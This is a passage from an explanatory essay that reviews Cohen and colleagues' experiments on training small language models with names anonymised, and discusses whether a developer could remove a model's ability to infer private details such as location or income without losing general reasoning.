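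For comparison, they trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same text with the names left in. They then fine-tuned both models on each test's training questions, because models this small do badly without it. The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Closed-book questions ask for a fact without providing any text that contains it.

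| Training text | Closed-book questions | Factual questions with a passage | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| Random tokens masked | 28.7% | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 20.9% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Three quarters replaced | 9.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
| All detected names replaced | 2.9% | 48.1% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary, then further training with names replaced | 28.5% | 46.8% | 58.9% |

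Replacing the names nearly eliminated recall and improved the other two scores by about five points each. The random-masking row shows a matched control, which hides as many tokens as the anonymised version but selects them without regard to names. It produced only a small part of either effect, so the results depend on which tokens are hidden, not only on how many.

The closed-book score is hard to interpret because Cohen and colleagues normally anonymise the test questions too, and no model could answer a question about where PERSON74 was born. They also list, without discussing it, a score of 2.9% with real names in the questions, which suggests that the knowledge is missing. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the people and places in a text from the model's internal activity. It was right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the one trained on anonymised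 text, so the internal trace of names was weaker but hadn't disappeared. The anonymisation software had also missed between 10 and 13% of the names in the training text.

The gain on questions with a passage may come partly from the format. If a passage contains four placeholders and the question asks for a person, the model has few candidates to choose from. When the researchers left the real names in a fact-checking test, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 89.6%, so the placeholders probably do help. A smaller problem is that the table gives averages of 43.1% and 48.1% for the four factual tests, but the separate results average 50.6% and 55.6%. The gap between the models is five points either way.

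The term "commonsense" also needs care. Guessing would score about 40% on average across the three tests, so both models are only 15 to 21 points above chance. Common sense is also largely stored knowledge. One question is whether a microwave heats a brick faster than a glass of water, and the answer depends on facts about microwaves and water. A model trained without names still learns those facts. "Knowledgeless" is therefore an overstatement, because the training removed facts attached to names but kept most of the others.

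The experiment does show that a model can lose nearly all its recall of named facts without getting worse at using evidence in its input. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, an anonymised model with about a billion parameters averaged 65.8, against 64.4 for its ordinary counterpart. Meta's own release of the same model, trained on far more text, scored 68.5. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the largest training set had 20 billion tokens. Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would persist with trillions of tokens, the scale used for leading models.

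The last row of the table is most relevant to anyone who wants to change an existing model. Continuing to train an ordinary model on anonymised text lowered recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%, about as much as masking random tokens did in a model trained from scratch. Keeping facts out from the start worked much better than trying to remove them afterwards, at least with this method.

### What this means for suppressing an inference

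A developer might want a model that can describe a holiday photograph but can't work out where a stranger lives. How much useful ability would the model lose?

Locating a photograph depends on many specific facts, such as which countries use which bollards. If the developer could remove those facts, the model might keep almost all of its ability to read, describe and reason. Cohen and colleagues' results support this for named facts in small models. Most people never ask a model about bollards, so the loss would mainly affect those who want such facts, such as someone trying to work out when and where an old family photograph was taken.

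However, a user can easily supply the facts a model lacks. Anyone who wants to locate a photograph could paste a guide to bollards into the prompt or use a model that can search the web. Cohen and colleagues found that their anonymised models made better use of supplied passages than ordinary models did. A model without the facts might therefore be hard to misuse casually but still work well for someone with a guide.

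Weakening a model's ability to make personal inferences could make it much less useful, because many of these inferences depend on combining weak evidence, which is also what makes these models useful. A model that infers someone's income from their rent, commute and complaints about school fees is doing much the same thing as one that infers an engine fault from a noise, a smell and a warning light. It is hard to see how a developer could weaken the first ability without weakening the second. For inferences like this, it would make more sense to train the model to decline the question, or to edit the text before the model sees it, than to try to remove the ability.

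Both views can be right about different attributes. Location seems to depend more on separable facts, and age more on ordinary reasoning, though o3 used both facts and the ability to weigh them in its answers about German streets. Even separable facts may also be useful for other tasks. For example, the knowledge of Latvian that lets the model identify the country in the Riga photograph also lets it translate a menu.

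Masking the input leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show which view is right for a given inference. It can give a rough estimate of how much accuracy would fall if the relevant knowledge were removed from the model. If hiding every bollard lowers accuracy by two points, making the model forget about bollards probably won't lower it by much more. The estimate can be too low if the model uses its knowledge of bollards to reconstruct the hidden ones from the rest of the road, and too high if the mask itself causes errors. It also doesn't measure what the model would lose on other tasks.

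To measure that loss, the developer has to test the model before and after changing it, both on the unwanted inference and on the tasks people want it for. Supplying the removed facts in the prompt would then be a useful check. If the model can locate photographs again, the change removed knowledge and left the reasoning in place. If it still can't, and a fact sheet did help the original model with unfamiliar cues, the change has probably damaged something more general.
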